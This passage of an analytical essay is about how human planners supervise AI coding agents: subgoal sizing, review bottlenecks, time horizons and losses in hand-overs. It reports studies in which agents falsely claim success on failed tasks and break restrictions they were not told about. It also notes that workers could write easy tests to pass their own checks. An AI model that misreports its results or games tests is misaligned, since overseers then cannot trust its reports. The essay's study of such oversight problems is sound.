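The limit of three to five sessions applied when people directed every session. To get past it, the engineers let agents choose the subgoals for large jobs, while they approved plans and checked results. Symphony's 500% increase therefore gives some idea of what a team might forgo by keeping human planners, but it is limited evidence because the team changed several other things at the same time and the report comes from the company that sells Codex.

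The number of merged changes also doesn't measure their value, since one change may fix a serious fault and another may only adjust the spacing of a button. Symphony made it so easy to start a task that the engineers began to try things they wouldn't previously have spent time on. Some of these were useful, but a team that takes on less important work can merge six times as many changes without producing six times the benefit.

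### More changes than people can read

Anthropic has seen an even larger rise. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure appears to be a peak, not a monthly average. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

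Anthropic says its bottleneck has moved from writing code to the infrastructure it built for people's pace of work, including the systems that store code and test it automatically. A team of seven replaced the storage system in five months. People's schedules still seem to affect the rate of merges, though. The chart shows fewer than 1,000 merges a day during a "Quiet week" at the end of July, and Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, was surprised that merges also slow down at weekends.

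The growth in useful research is probably much smaller than the growth in code. Anthropic reported earlier that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

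At 5 minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, a full working day for more than 300 people. A firm with this much output has to assign many reviewers or have people read only part of it.

Honeycomb, a smaller firm that makes software for monitoring other software, still requires a person to approve every change. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Between January and March 2026, the number of people using Claude Code rose only from 59 to 64, but monthly sessions per user rose from 21 to 70. Honeycomb says this happened because the same engineers stopped watching every step after a better model came out. In the formula, this is a longer neglect time.

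The median engineer merged about 45% more changes, and the most productive engineers gained much more. Incidents, or problems with the running service, rose roughly in line with the number of changes. Honeycomb had 53 in the second quarter of 2026, 2.9 times its quarterly average for 2024.

Honeycomb regards itself as an outlier. It cites the research firm DX's study of about 400 companies, in which a 65% rise in AI use brought only about 8% more merged pull requests.

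Data from larger groups of firms suggest that review is one reason the gains are often small. Hyrax (2026) summarises records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As AI use rose, developers completed 34% more tasks, but the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%. Merges with no review rose by 31.3%.

A modest increase in work can lengthen reviews this much if the reviewers are already busy. If a reviewer's load rises from 71% to 95%, which is 34% more work, the queueing formula predicts that the total time in review, including the wait, will grow more than fivefold. This doesn't prove that queues caused the increase in the Faros data, since longer or harder changes would also take more time to review.

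LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* likewise reports bottlenecks in review across 4,800 teams. LinearB sells tools for managing such teams, so it has an interest in the problem. According to another Hyrax article on the LinearB data, AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times as long before a reviewer picks them up, and teams accept 32.7% of them, compared with 84.4% of those written by people. If a person reviews every one, each accepted AI change takes about three reviews, compared with 1.2 for a human change.

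Some of the longer wait may come from reviewers choosing what to review next. Pull requests from AI agents tend to be longer, and reviewers may leave the long ones for later. The queueing formula assumes that reviewers take pull requests in the order they arrive.

Writing code faster can leave software delivery unchanged. Dubach reports that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91% and the standard measures of how quickly and reliably they delivered software did not change.

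Many firms now use AI for the reviews too, as Sumner did when converting Bun. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an AI agent. AI review lets one person direct more workers by shortening each interaction, but the person then knows less about what the workers have done.

AI companies may be aiming for even higher ratios. LeadDev quotes an engineer, Son Luong Ngoc, who believes most AI labs now want 10 engineers to supervise 1,000 coding agents. With 100 agents each, an engineer would have less than 5 minutes for each agent in an eight-hour day. By the fan-out formula, if each interaction takes 5 minutes, each agent must be able to work alone for 495 minutes, or more than eight hours, between interactions.

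## How large each subgoal should be

An engineer can lengthen the time between interactions by giving each worker more to do. If she assigns 400 files of a migration at once instead of 40 at a time, she makes one decision instead of ten. But if the worker misreads her instructions on the first file, she may find the same mistake in all 400. The worker will also settle questions she might have wanted to settle herself, such as what to do when other code relies on a bug in the old library. So the size of a subgoal affects how much control she keeps as well as how quickly the work gets done.

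### A model of the best size

Suppose each subgoal takes the worker time T, and each checkpoint adds a turnaround time c. Failures occur randomly at a constant rate, with mean time M between them. The engineer discovers a failure only at the checkpoint, and the worker then redoes the whole subgoal.

The worker gets through a subgoal without failing with probability e^(−T/M), so it needs e^(T/M) attempts on average. Each attempt takes T + c. Dividing the total by T gives the time spent per unit of useful work:

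(T + c)e^(T/M)/T

Larger subgoals spread the cost of a checkpoint over more work, but they also fail more often and waste more when they do. The two effects balance when T² + cT = cM. If c is small compared with M, the best size is close to

T = √(cM)

If c is 10 minutes and M is 8 hours, the best subgoal size is about 65 minutes, and the job takes 32% longer than the work alone would. If M is 32 hours, the best size is about 134 minutes and the extra time falls to 15%.

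| Subgoal size | Extra time if M is 8 hours | Extra time if M is 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 104% | 101% |
| 30 minutes | 42% | 35% |
| 65 minutes | 32% | 19% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 15% |
| 4 hours | 72% | 18% |
| 8 hours | 177% | 31% |

The engineer doesn't need to know M precisely, because a subgoal half or twice the best size adds only 7 to 10 percentage points when M is 8 hours. The best size grows roughly with the square root of M, so a worker that fails a quarter as often should get subgoals only about twice as large. A slower planner should set larger subgoals. If the turnaround averages two hours and M is 8 hours, the best size is about three hours, and the job takes 2.4 times as long as the work alone.

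T and M are both measured in clock time rather than hours of human work, which matters when the worker is fast. Suppose the worker is five times as fast as a person and fails once per 8 hours of human work, which is once every 96 minutes of clock time. With a 10-minute turnaround, the best subgoal takes the worker 26 minutes and contains about 2.2 hours of human work. The engineer makes decisions more often than with a worker at human speed, and each decision covers twice as much work.

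An engineer who directs many workers may care more about saving her own attention than about finishing one project quickly. If only her attention counts, she should minimise the time she spends per hour of useful work, c·e^(T/M)/T, which is smallest when T = M. With M at 8 hours, she would assign eight-hour subgoals, even though 63% of the attempts would fail. Each hour of useful work would then take 3.4 minutes of her time, compared with 10.6 minutes for 65-minute subgoals. When worker time is cheap, firms therefore have a reason to make subgoals much larger than the size that finishes a project soonest.

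In the model, c is fixed, but longer results take longer to read. If reading time grows in proportion to the work, larger subgoals don't reduce the total time the engineer spends reading. They save only the fixed part of each checkpoint, such as the time it takes to notice that the worker has finished and remember what it was doing.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model overstates the disadvantage of large subgoals when part of a failed one is usable. If the worker goes wrong on the 30th of 40 files, the engineer can keep the first 29. If she could always find the first fault instantly and keep everything before it, the best size with M at 8 hours would rise from 65 to 95 minutes, and the extra time would fall from 32% to 22%. In practice, finding the fault takes time, which reduces this gain.

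The model also assumes that checkpoints catch every failure. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the recent AI agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. An engineer who relies on such tests will build later subgoals on faulty work, and people who review the work also miss errors.

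Redoing a subgoal doesn't help if the worker has already sent an email to the wrong customer or deleted the only copy of a file. An irreversible action needs a checkpoint immediately before it, even if the worker has done little since the last one. In the migration, the engineer should check the work just before the worker releases the new version, even if she checked it an hour earlier.

A second attempt may also be much less likely to succeed than assumed in the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of a length at which a GPT-5-based agent succeeded about half the time, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Sending a subgoal back unchanged is useless if the agent always fails at it. The engineer has to rewrite it, split it or do it herself, and repeated failures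 suggest that she should.

Failures don't seem to come at a constant rate either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily with length beyond that. If the pieces of one job behave like separate tasks, cutting a 30-minute subgoal into ten 3-minute ones creates ten chances to fail, each nearly as large as the chance of failing the 30-minute subgoal. A worker with a 95% chance of success on each piece would get through all ten without a failure only about 60% of the time. But a piece of a job the worker already understands may be easier than a new task of the same length, so this is a rough warning against very small subgoals.

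Failures may also cluster near the start of an assignment, when the worker is still interpreting it. One way to model this is to replace T/M in the formula with (T/λ)^0.7, choosing λ so that the worker still has a 50% chance of lasting about five and a half hours. The best subgoal size falls only from 65 minutes to 59, but the extra time rises from 32% to 44% because each new subgoal starts with another period of high risk.

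### An experiment on when people should check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed model in *When Should Users Check?* and tested it with people. They first watched eight participants supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

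The model gives each step its own probability of success and adds up the expected time for these activities. Suppose the person last confirmed step i and next checks at step j. If every step after i is right, she spends only the time needed to confirm them. If the first error is at step m, she also inspects each step from i + 1 to m and writes a correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

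These checkpoints need not be evenly spaced. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a simulated task more likely to fail, the program placed more checks there. In another simulation, of a 16-step image-editing task, it checked almost every step when each step's chance of success was 70% or less. When that chance was 99%, it checked only at the end.

The main experiment had 48 participants from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the checkpoints the model recommended and once with a single check at the end. The recommended checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. With them, participants spent more time confirming, but the agents had less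 to redo.

The time saved by checking along the way depended on where the agent went wrong. Checking saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The experimenters put an error in all but one of each participant's runs. With the step accuracies they assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and extra checks would only have added time to those runs, so the average saving in real use would probably be smaller. The participants also had nothing else to do, whereas an engineer might be in a meeting when her worker reaches a checkpoint.

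Catching early errors saves a lot, which suggests starting with small subgoals and enlarging them after a few successes. One participant compared this to working with a new employee, whose intermediate work she would want to see until she trusted them. In the migration plan, the engineer similarly has the worker convert three files as a trial before the rest. But thinking a task is easy is a poor reason to skip checks. Many participants considered filling a shopping cart trivial, though agents often got it wrong.

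### What AI workers can finish alone

To use the formula, the engineer needs an estimate of M. The best-known measurements come from METR, which defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and notes that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. If failures came at a constant rate, M would be the time horizon divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the time horizon, so an M of 8 hours would correspond to a time horizon of about five and a half hours.

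The best models had roughly that horizon at the start of 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could do tasks of about 12 hours. The second figure was very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

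*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, uses a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months.

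A horizon of 40 hours implies an M of about 58 hours of human work. If the worker is five times as fast as a person and each checkpoint takes 10 minutes, the formula gives a best subgoal size of about six and a half hours of human work, which the worker would do in 78 minutes. The best size grows with the square root of M, so it would double about every seven months if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months.

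A 50% chance of success is too low for many purposes. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that people need more reliability when success is hard to verify or failure has serious consequences. If the failure rate were constant, a worker with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, 95% of the time on 3-hour tasks and 99% of the time on 35-minute tasks. These are extrapolations, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

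METR's standard tasks are also easier to delegate than most work. They are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need little background knowledge. The people whose times were used to measure each task were new to it, and probably took longer than someone who knew the project would. The November update added work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

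Results from everyday research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finish without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
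|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the increase can't be attributed to better agents alone. The October figures also conflict with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, agents that finish 46% of tasks in the first group should finish about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they finished 35%. Researchers may choose their longest assignments more carefully, which would help explain the difference.

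If we treat tasks in the 2-to-4-hour group as 3 hours long, their 46% success rate implies an M of about 3.9 hours of human work. With the same fast worker and 10-minute checkpoint as before, the best subgoal contains about 1.4 hours of human work, less than a quarter of what the formula gives for METR's results. The kind of work affects success at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A planner should therefore estimate M separately for each kind of work.

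People sometimes step in before a checkpoint. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* of September 2026, found that over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If interventions came at random and the average task was six hours long, people stepped in at least once for every nine hours of human work. The time between human decisions can therefore be much shorter than the assignment. An engineer who gives a worker a whole day's work but corrects it twice during the day keeps more control than you would expect from the size of the subgoal, but she also has to keep watching.

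Assignments are nevertheless getting larger. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use, reports a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

### When a worker stops being short-horizon

Hours are a poor measure of how much planning a subgoal involves. METR notes that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another. Converting 40 similar files might take a person ten hours, but the worker makes much the same small decisions for each file. Ten hours of debugging a complex system involves more planning, because each repair can reveal a new problem and the worker must keep deciding what to try next based on everything it has already tried.

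A more useful criterion is whether one subgoal includes both a choice and its later payoff. This would happen if the engineer combined writing the tests with converting the files. The worker could then write easy tests and pass them before the engineer saw the tests or the files, and training on the combined subgoal would bring back the incentive that one-step training removes. Ten hours of repetitive conversion can meet this criterion even when a two-hour subgoal does not.

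A worker has also moved beyond a short horizon when it starts dividing its assignment into subgoals, as OpenAI's agents did with the larger tasks in Symphony. The engineer may still write the assignment, but she no longer chooses the subgoals.

By these tests, a worker can do work that would take a human half a day or more and still be short-horizon, if the engineer has fixed the method and the finishing condition. She can rarely do this for a week of interdependent work, because she can't foresee most of the choices that will come up. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This suggests researchers keep the broadest decisions for themselves, but the amount of text is a weak measure, because an agent can choose the direction of a week's work in one sentence.

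The formula has no term for control, so it would give week-long subgoals if workers became reliable enough. With 10-minute checkpoints and workers five times as fast as people, that would happen at a time horizon of about 34 working weeks. The best models would reach that horizon in about a year and a half if the present doubling rate continued. For a planner who cares only about saving her own attention, the best size is M. On METR's results, M is already about 58 hours of human work, well over a working week.

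## What is lost when a task is split and handed over

Larger subgoals mean fewer hand-overs, and a hand-over can make the result worse even if the planner and the worker both do their parts perfectly. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal outside. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the goal. The far door is 6 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. A planner divides the trip into "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and the robot does each part in as few steps as possible. It leaves by the near door, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of 10.

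*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) uses a similar maze to distinguish two kinds of solution to a task that a programmer has divided into subtasks. A solution is *hierarchically optimal* if no other solution that follows the same division does better overall. It is *recursively optimal* if the system does each subtask in the way that is best for that subtask alone. The 15-step trip is recursively optimal and the 10-step trip is hierarchically optimal. Both follow the planner's division, so the five extra steps come entirely from judging the first subgoal by itself.

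The same thing can happen in the date-library migration if the engineer asks only for a batch of files that pass their tests. The quickest method may be to add a small adapter that still calls the old library. The tests pass, but the worker must change every file again before removing the old library.

A plan can also rule out the best solution. If the engineer tells the worker to convert all 400 files, the worker can't save time by deleting the 100 that nobody uses. People may also favour subgoals that are easy to plan. In a maze experiment that He, Correa and colleagues describe in *Structurally Guided Task Decomposition in Spatial Navigation Tasks (Student Abstract)*, 67.5% of participants did so by the end.

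### Telling the worker what comes next

Dietterich's remedy is to give each way of finishing a subtask its own value. Suppose the planner tells the robot that the near door is worth −12 and the far door −4, and each step subtracts 1. The near door is three steps away, for a total of −15, and the far door is six steps away, for a total of −10, so the robot takes the far door.

The planner's values can be rough. The true difference between the doors is 8 points, but from this starting point the robot chooses correctly as long as the planner rates the near door more than 3 points below the far one. A simple order to use the far door doesn't adjust to where the robot starts. If the robot starts 1 step from the near door and 10 from the far one, obeying the order takes 14 steps, while using the near door takes 13.

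In larger tasks, someone has to guess these values. Dietterich describes a method that starts with guesses, solves the whole task and corrects them, but repeating this can take as long as solving the undivided task. The person splitting the task can also easily set the wrong condition for finishing a subtask. In Dietterich's maze, if the second subtask also counted as finished when the robot left the second room, the robot would usually go back and forth between the rooms forever.

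Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, divide the value of an action into three parts:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward during the action, Q_c is the reward from then until the subtask ends, and Q_e is the reward after that. A worker judged only on its subgoal ignores Q_e. Marthi and colleagues trained a simulated taxi this way, and it became too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. The loss was slight, but they removed it by having each task pass the value of the possible end states down to its subtasks.

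These values need to cover only things that matter later and that the subtask can affect. A taxi's route, for example, affects how much fuel it has left but not the stock market. If a subtask can end in only one way, there is nothing to pass on, and splitting the task there loses nothing. Finding every use of the old library comes close to this, because there is only one complete list. Converting a batch of files can end in many different states that all pass the tests.

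The remedy weakens the safety case for short-horizon workers, because a worker that takes account of Q_e is again optimizing for later steps. How much this matters depends on where the values come from. If training derives them from what happened later, the incentive to write easy tests comes back. If the engineer sets them before the work starts, the worker gains nothing from a later benefit that she did not foresee. But she then has to predict which end states will help, and the accuracy of her predictions limits how good the worker's choices can be.

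### Requirements that nobody states

Planners also leave things out of their instructions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks and ran them with 20 combinations of models and agent software. The results with complete instructions and with missing information were:

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
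|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

The tasks included tools that broke the restrictions, so violations were probably more common than in ordinary work. But a missing restriction is dangerous in ordinary work too, because the planner may not notice it. When an agent lacks a goal, it usually fails to finish, so the planner can see that something is wrong, whereas an agent that doesn't know about a restriction finishes as often as one that does, and its result may look fine.

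Planners leave some requirements unstated because they think any solution will meet them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre, but doesn't say so because they believe every route goes through it. The agent knows about the metro and sends them underground, so they miss the centre. An engineer might similarly assume that any conversion will use the company's time-zone settings, because the old library always did.

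Tulli and colleagues' method starts with a set of beliefs the user might hold about the environment. For each belief, it finds the *bottlenecks*, the places every route to the goal would have to pass through if the belief were true, and treats them as possible unstated subgoals. The robot then works out which of them it can visit on one trip. If it can visit them all, it asks nothing. Otherwise it asks whether the user needs the ones it can't reach, and continues until it has a route that is sure to satisfy the user or knows that none exists.

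In a simulated 8 × 8 maze, the method took an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 when the robot asked about every bottleneck. It saved no questions in a four-room layout of the same size. The calculation took more than five minutes for a grid of only 64 positions, so the method would need much faster approximations before it could handle something like a software project.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single question and one that asked 5 or 22, depending on the scenario. Of these people, 68.5% said they would buy the robot that asked a single question. The method assumes that users answer correctly, but participants' answers matched the best course of action only 68.1% of the time. If people make similar mistakes about their own requirements, asking fewer questions won't be enough.

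### Asking the planner

A worker can recover some missing information by asking. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from 100 tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in at least one of three attempts. Without those details, it completed 47% of the tasks within three attempts, and 78% when it could question a simulated user.

Each question interrupts the planner and may add a full turnaround time. Pu and colleagues tested this trade-off by telling another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In 300 runs with the first instruction, the model asked 266 questions, which raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points. In 300 runs with the second, it asked 124, which raised the score by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added less than half as much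 per question as the first 124, so a planner with many workers may reasonably tell them to ask less.

Agents often fail to ask when they should. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 516 tasks in which an agent had to clarify a request, report that it was impossible, or get approval before acting. For example, a user might ask to exchange a shirt for a larger size that has sold out. The best system, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks.

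Some agents didn't notice the problem. Others noticed it but invented the missing information, asked a question too vague to be useful, or forgot the original requirements after getting an answer. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, a useful question must be one the user can answer, about something that affects success. An engineer may know why the company wants a new date library but not which of its functions handles leap seconds.

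Agents are particularly bad at asking about restrictions they haven't heard of. They can carry on without knowing them, so they have little reason to suspect that they need to ask. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received complete instructions, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

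### What the worker doesn't report

Workers learn things their planners don't know, a familiar problem in factories and firms. Suppose the AI worker is converting a batch of 40 files and discovers that the new library can't handle dates before 1970, and that the company's archive is full of them. The files in its batch contain no such dates and pass their tests. If training rewards the worker only for those files, mentioning the archive earns it no reward. A commercial model may mention the problem anyway, because its developers trained it more broadly to be helpful.

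The engineer can ask the worker, as part of the subgoal, to warn her of anything that might change the plan. To do this well, the worker has to know the plan and think about its later steps. The engineer also has to judge the answer, and if it contains no warnings, she can't easily tell whether there are no problems or the worker noticed some and didn't report them.

Even a report of success may be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents wrongly claimed success in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail conversations, but in only 3% of failed telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed too, so the checking may not explain the whole gap. Agents falsely claimed success in about 6% of all conversations, since most attempts succeeded.

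A planner who doesn't learn about failures can't adapt. In *SCOPE* (2025), a study of planning in text-based environments, a worker with a fixed list of achievable subgoals succeeded 24% of the time, because nobody changed the plan when the worker failed at a subgoal. A manager trained to propose different subgoals after a failure did much better.

An honest writer can also leave something important out of a report because they don't yet understand it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small games whose rules the players had to discover. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. With all six models, the chain of eight agents lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

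Liu then varied what the agents received. In the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, its average scores in the last four rounds were:

| What each new agent received | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| No hand-over: one agent played throughout | 4.24 |

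Replacing the agent caused no loss if the new one had the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. A rule that takes several rounds to work out begins as a few odd observations, and a writer who doesn't know they matter leaves them out. Asking the writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. These games are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real work are as large.

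Restrictions can also weaken as they pass from one agent to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how a summary can turn an order to stop into a caveat, or a named person's duty into an optional check. In the migration, "do not release until the finance team approves" might become "finance may want to look at this".

### Losses that better instructions can't remove

Better instructions help when the planner already has the missing information. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build other AI agents, an AI coordinator gave coding work to assistants. In 29 of 292 cases, the coordinator had a necessary detail but left it out of its instructions. Among the compliance-review systems it built, those affected by these omissions averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

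Chen and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the loss complete instructions can recover. GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the user refused to answer questions, and 78.1% when it had all the answers from the start. When it could ask questions, it completed 41.8%, but this count was stricter because it also required the model to ask every necessary question. A real planner often can't supply all the answers in advance, because nobody knows that the shirt has sold out until the worker tries to order it.

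Splitting a task inherently loses some of the facts that emerge during the work, although a good way of reporting them back to the planner reduces the loss. It also forces a choice between a worker that ignores later steps and one that takes some account of them. Summaries lose information too, however well the planner words the request. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) found that letting a coordinating agent consult the original records improved its decisions even when it already made the best possible use of the reports.

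In theory, a system that divides a decision among several agents can't beat a single decision-maker with the same information, unless one of the agents learns something new. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that this result assumes the single decision-maker uses all its information equally well. Language models often make more mistakes as the text they must keep track of grows. Splitting a task then helps if starting afresh prevents more errors than the hand-overs add. Anchan and Sen predicted that, for a small model reconciling a ledger, splitting would start to help at about 10 transactions. They tested ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and at each size a chain of agents that each handled five transactions did better than a single agent.

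An AI planner can get this benefit too, and it can limit the losses better than a person can because it can read much more of the record. An engineer has time to read only a small part of what a fast worker writes, so she usually has to plan from a summary.

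## Why the quality of human plans limits the result

Even a perfect worker produces a poor result if it follows a poor plan. Suppose the engineer picks a new date library whose developers abandon it a year later. Her AI workers may convert all 400 files without a mistake, but the company will have to migrate again. Faster or more reliable workers wouldn't have helped, because she made the mistake before they started.

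### Choosing among several plans

A simple model shows how much depends on the planner's judgement. Suppose the engineer has k possible plans, whose true values follow a normal distribution. She can't see the true values, so she picks the plan that looks best to her. If her ratings have a correlation of r with the true values, and their errors are also normally distributed, her choice beats a randomly picked plan by an average of

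r × E(k)

standard deviations. E(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten plans and 2.51 for 100. The factor r appears because a plan she rates z standard deviations above the mean has an expected true value only rz above it.

| Plans to choose from | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
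| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |

Suppose the possible plans for a migration take 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days. An engineer whose estimates correlate with the plans' actual durations at r = 0.5, choosing from ten plans, will on average pick one that takes about 8.5 days. A perfect judge would pick one that takes 6.9. Doubling the workers' speed halves both figures, so the migration still takes 22% longer than it would with perfect judgement.

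More plans are a weak substitute for better judgement. A perfect judge with three plans does better than this engineer with ten, and she would need almost 600 plans to match a perfect judge with ten. Choosing from 100 plans instead of ten would shorten the migration by about a day, but reading the extra 90 would take her 15 hours at 10 minutes each. An AI could write the extra plans, but she would then be choosing among an AI's plans instead of making her own.

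The model also predicts that her favourite of the ten plans will look 1.54 standard deviations better than average but turn out only half that much better. An engineer who doesn't expect this may blame her workers for a shortfall that came from the plan.

### Trying plans instead of predicting

Experiments with cheap workers can replace some of this judgement. The engineer could have ten workers each try a different plan on the same three files, then choose the plan that worked best. If the trial results have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the full migration, her choice will be 1.39 standard deviations better than average, and the migration will take 7.2 days instead of 8.5. The trials run at the same time, so they add little delay. Each worker still does one bounded piece of work, and no AI has to plan.

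This works when outcomes appear quickly and the engineer can measure what she cares about. A trial on three files can show how long a conversion takes, but not whether the library's developers will still maintain it in five years, and it reveals little about how easily other programmers can change the new code.

Experimenting also takes many more trials when a plan contains several choices that affect one another. Five successive choices with ten options each make 100,000 possible plans. The engineer can test one choice at a time only if she can tell from each result how well that choice will serve the later steps, which requires the foresight she was trying to do without.

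### Subgoals that save the planner's effort

People prefer subgoals that are easy to plan, which can be a sensible way to save effort. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues) gives the example of someone who wants to go from work to the post office but rarely makes that trip. They could work out the best route, but if they already know the way there from a café they often visit, they may go to the café first, even if it is slightly out of the way.

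In Correa and colleagues' model, a planner tries to minimise the number of steps in a route plus the time it takes to find it. Suppose a person needs 8 units of time to find the direct route, which takes 10 steps, and 3 units to find the route through the café, which takes 12. The café route is better for this person because its total is 15 rather than 18. For an AI worker that can find either route almost instantly, the direct route is better because it is two steps shorter.

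The best subgoal depends on how the planner searches. In one simulation, a subgoal halfway to the destination reduced the work for two systematic search methods. The same subgoal increased the work for a program that wandered at random, because the program might otherwise have reached the destination without passing through that point.

Correa and colleagues compared their computer model with computer models of other theories on 11,117 small networks of eight locations each, then tested people on 30 of the networks. Of the 952 people who finished the experiment, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included. Each of them made 30 longer trips through one network, seeing only the connections from their current location, and then answered questions about which locations they would use as subgoals.

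Among the theories that explain why a subgoal would be useful, one version of Correa and colleagues' model matched people's answers best. This version searches one step ahead, then two, then three, until it finds the destination. A simple rule of thumb, choosing locations that lie on many of the shortest routes, matched the answers even better. The rule picks much the same subgoals as the model, so people may use it as an easy approximation.

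The evidence that people use these subgoals to choose their routes is weaker. When several routes were equally short, 75.4% of the routes participants took were consistent with the subgoal they later named, compared with the 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help.

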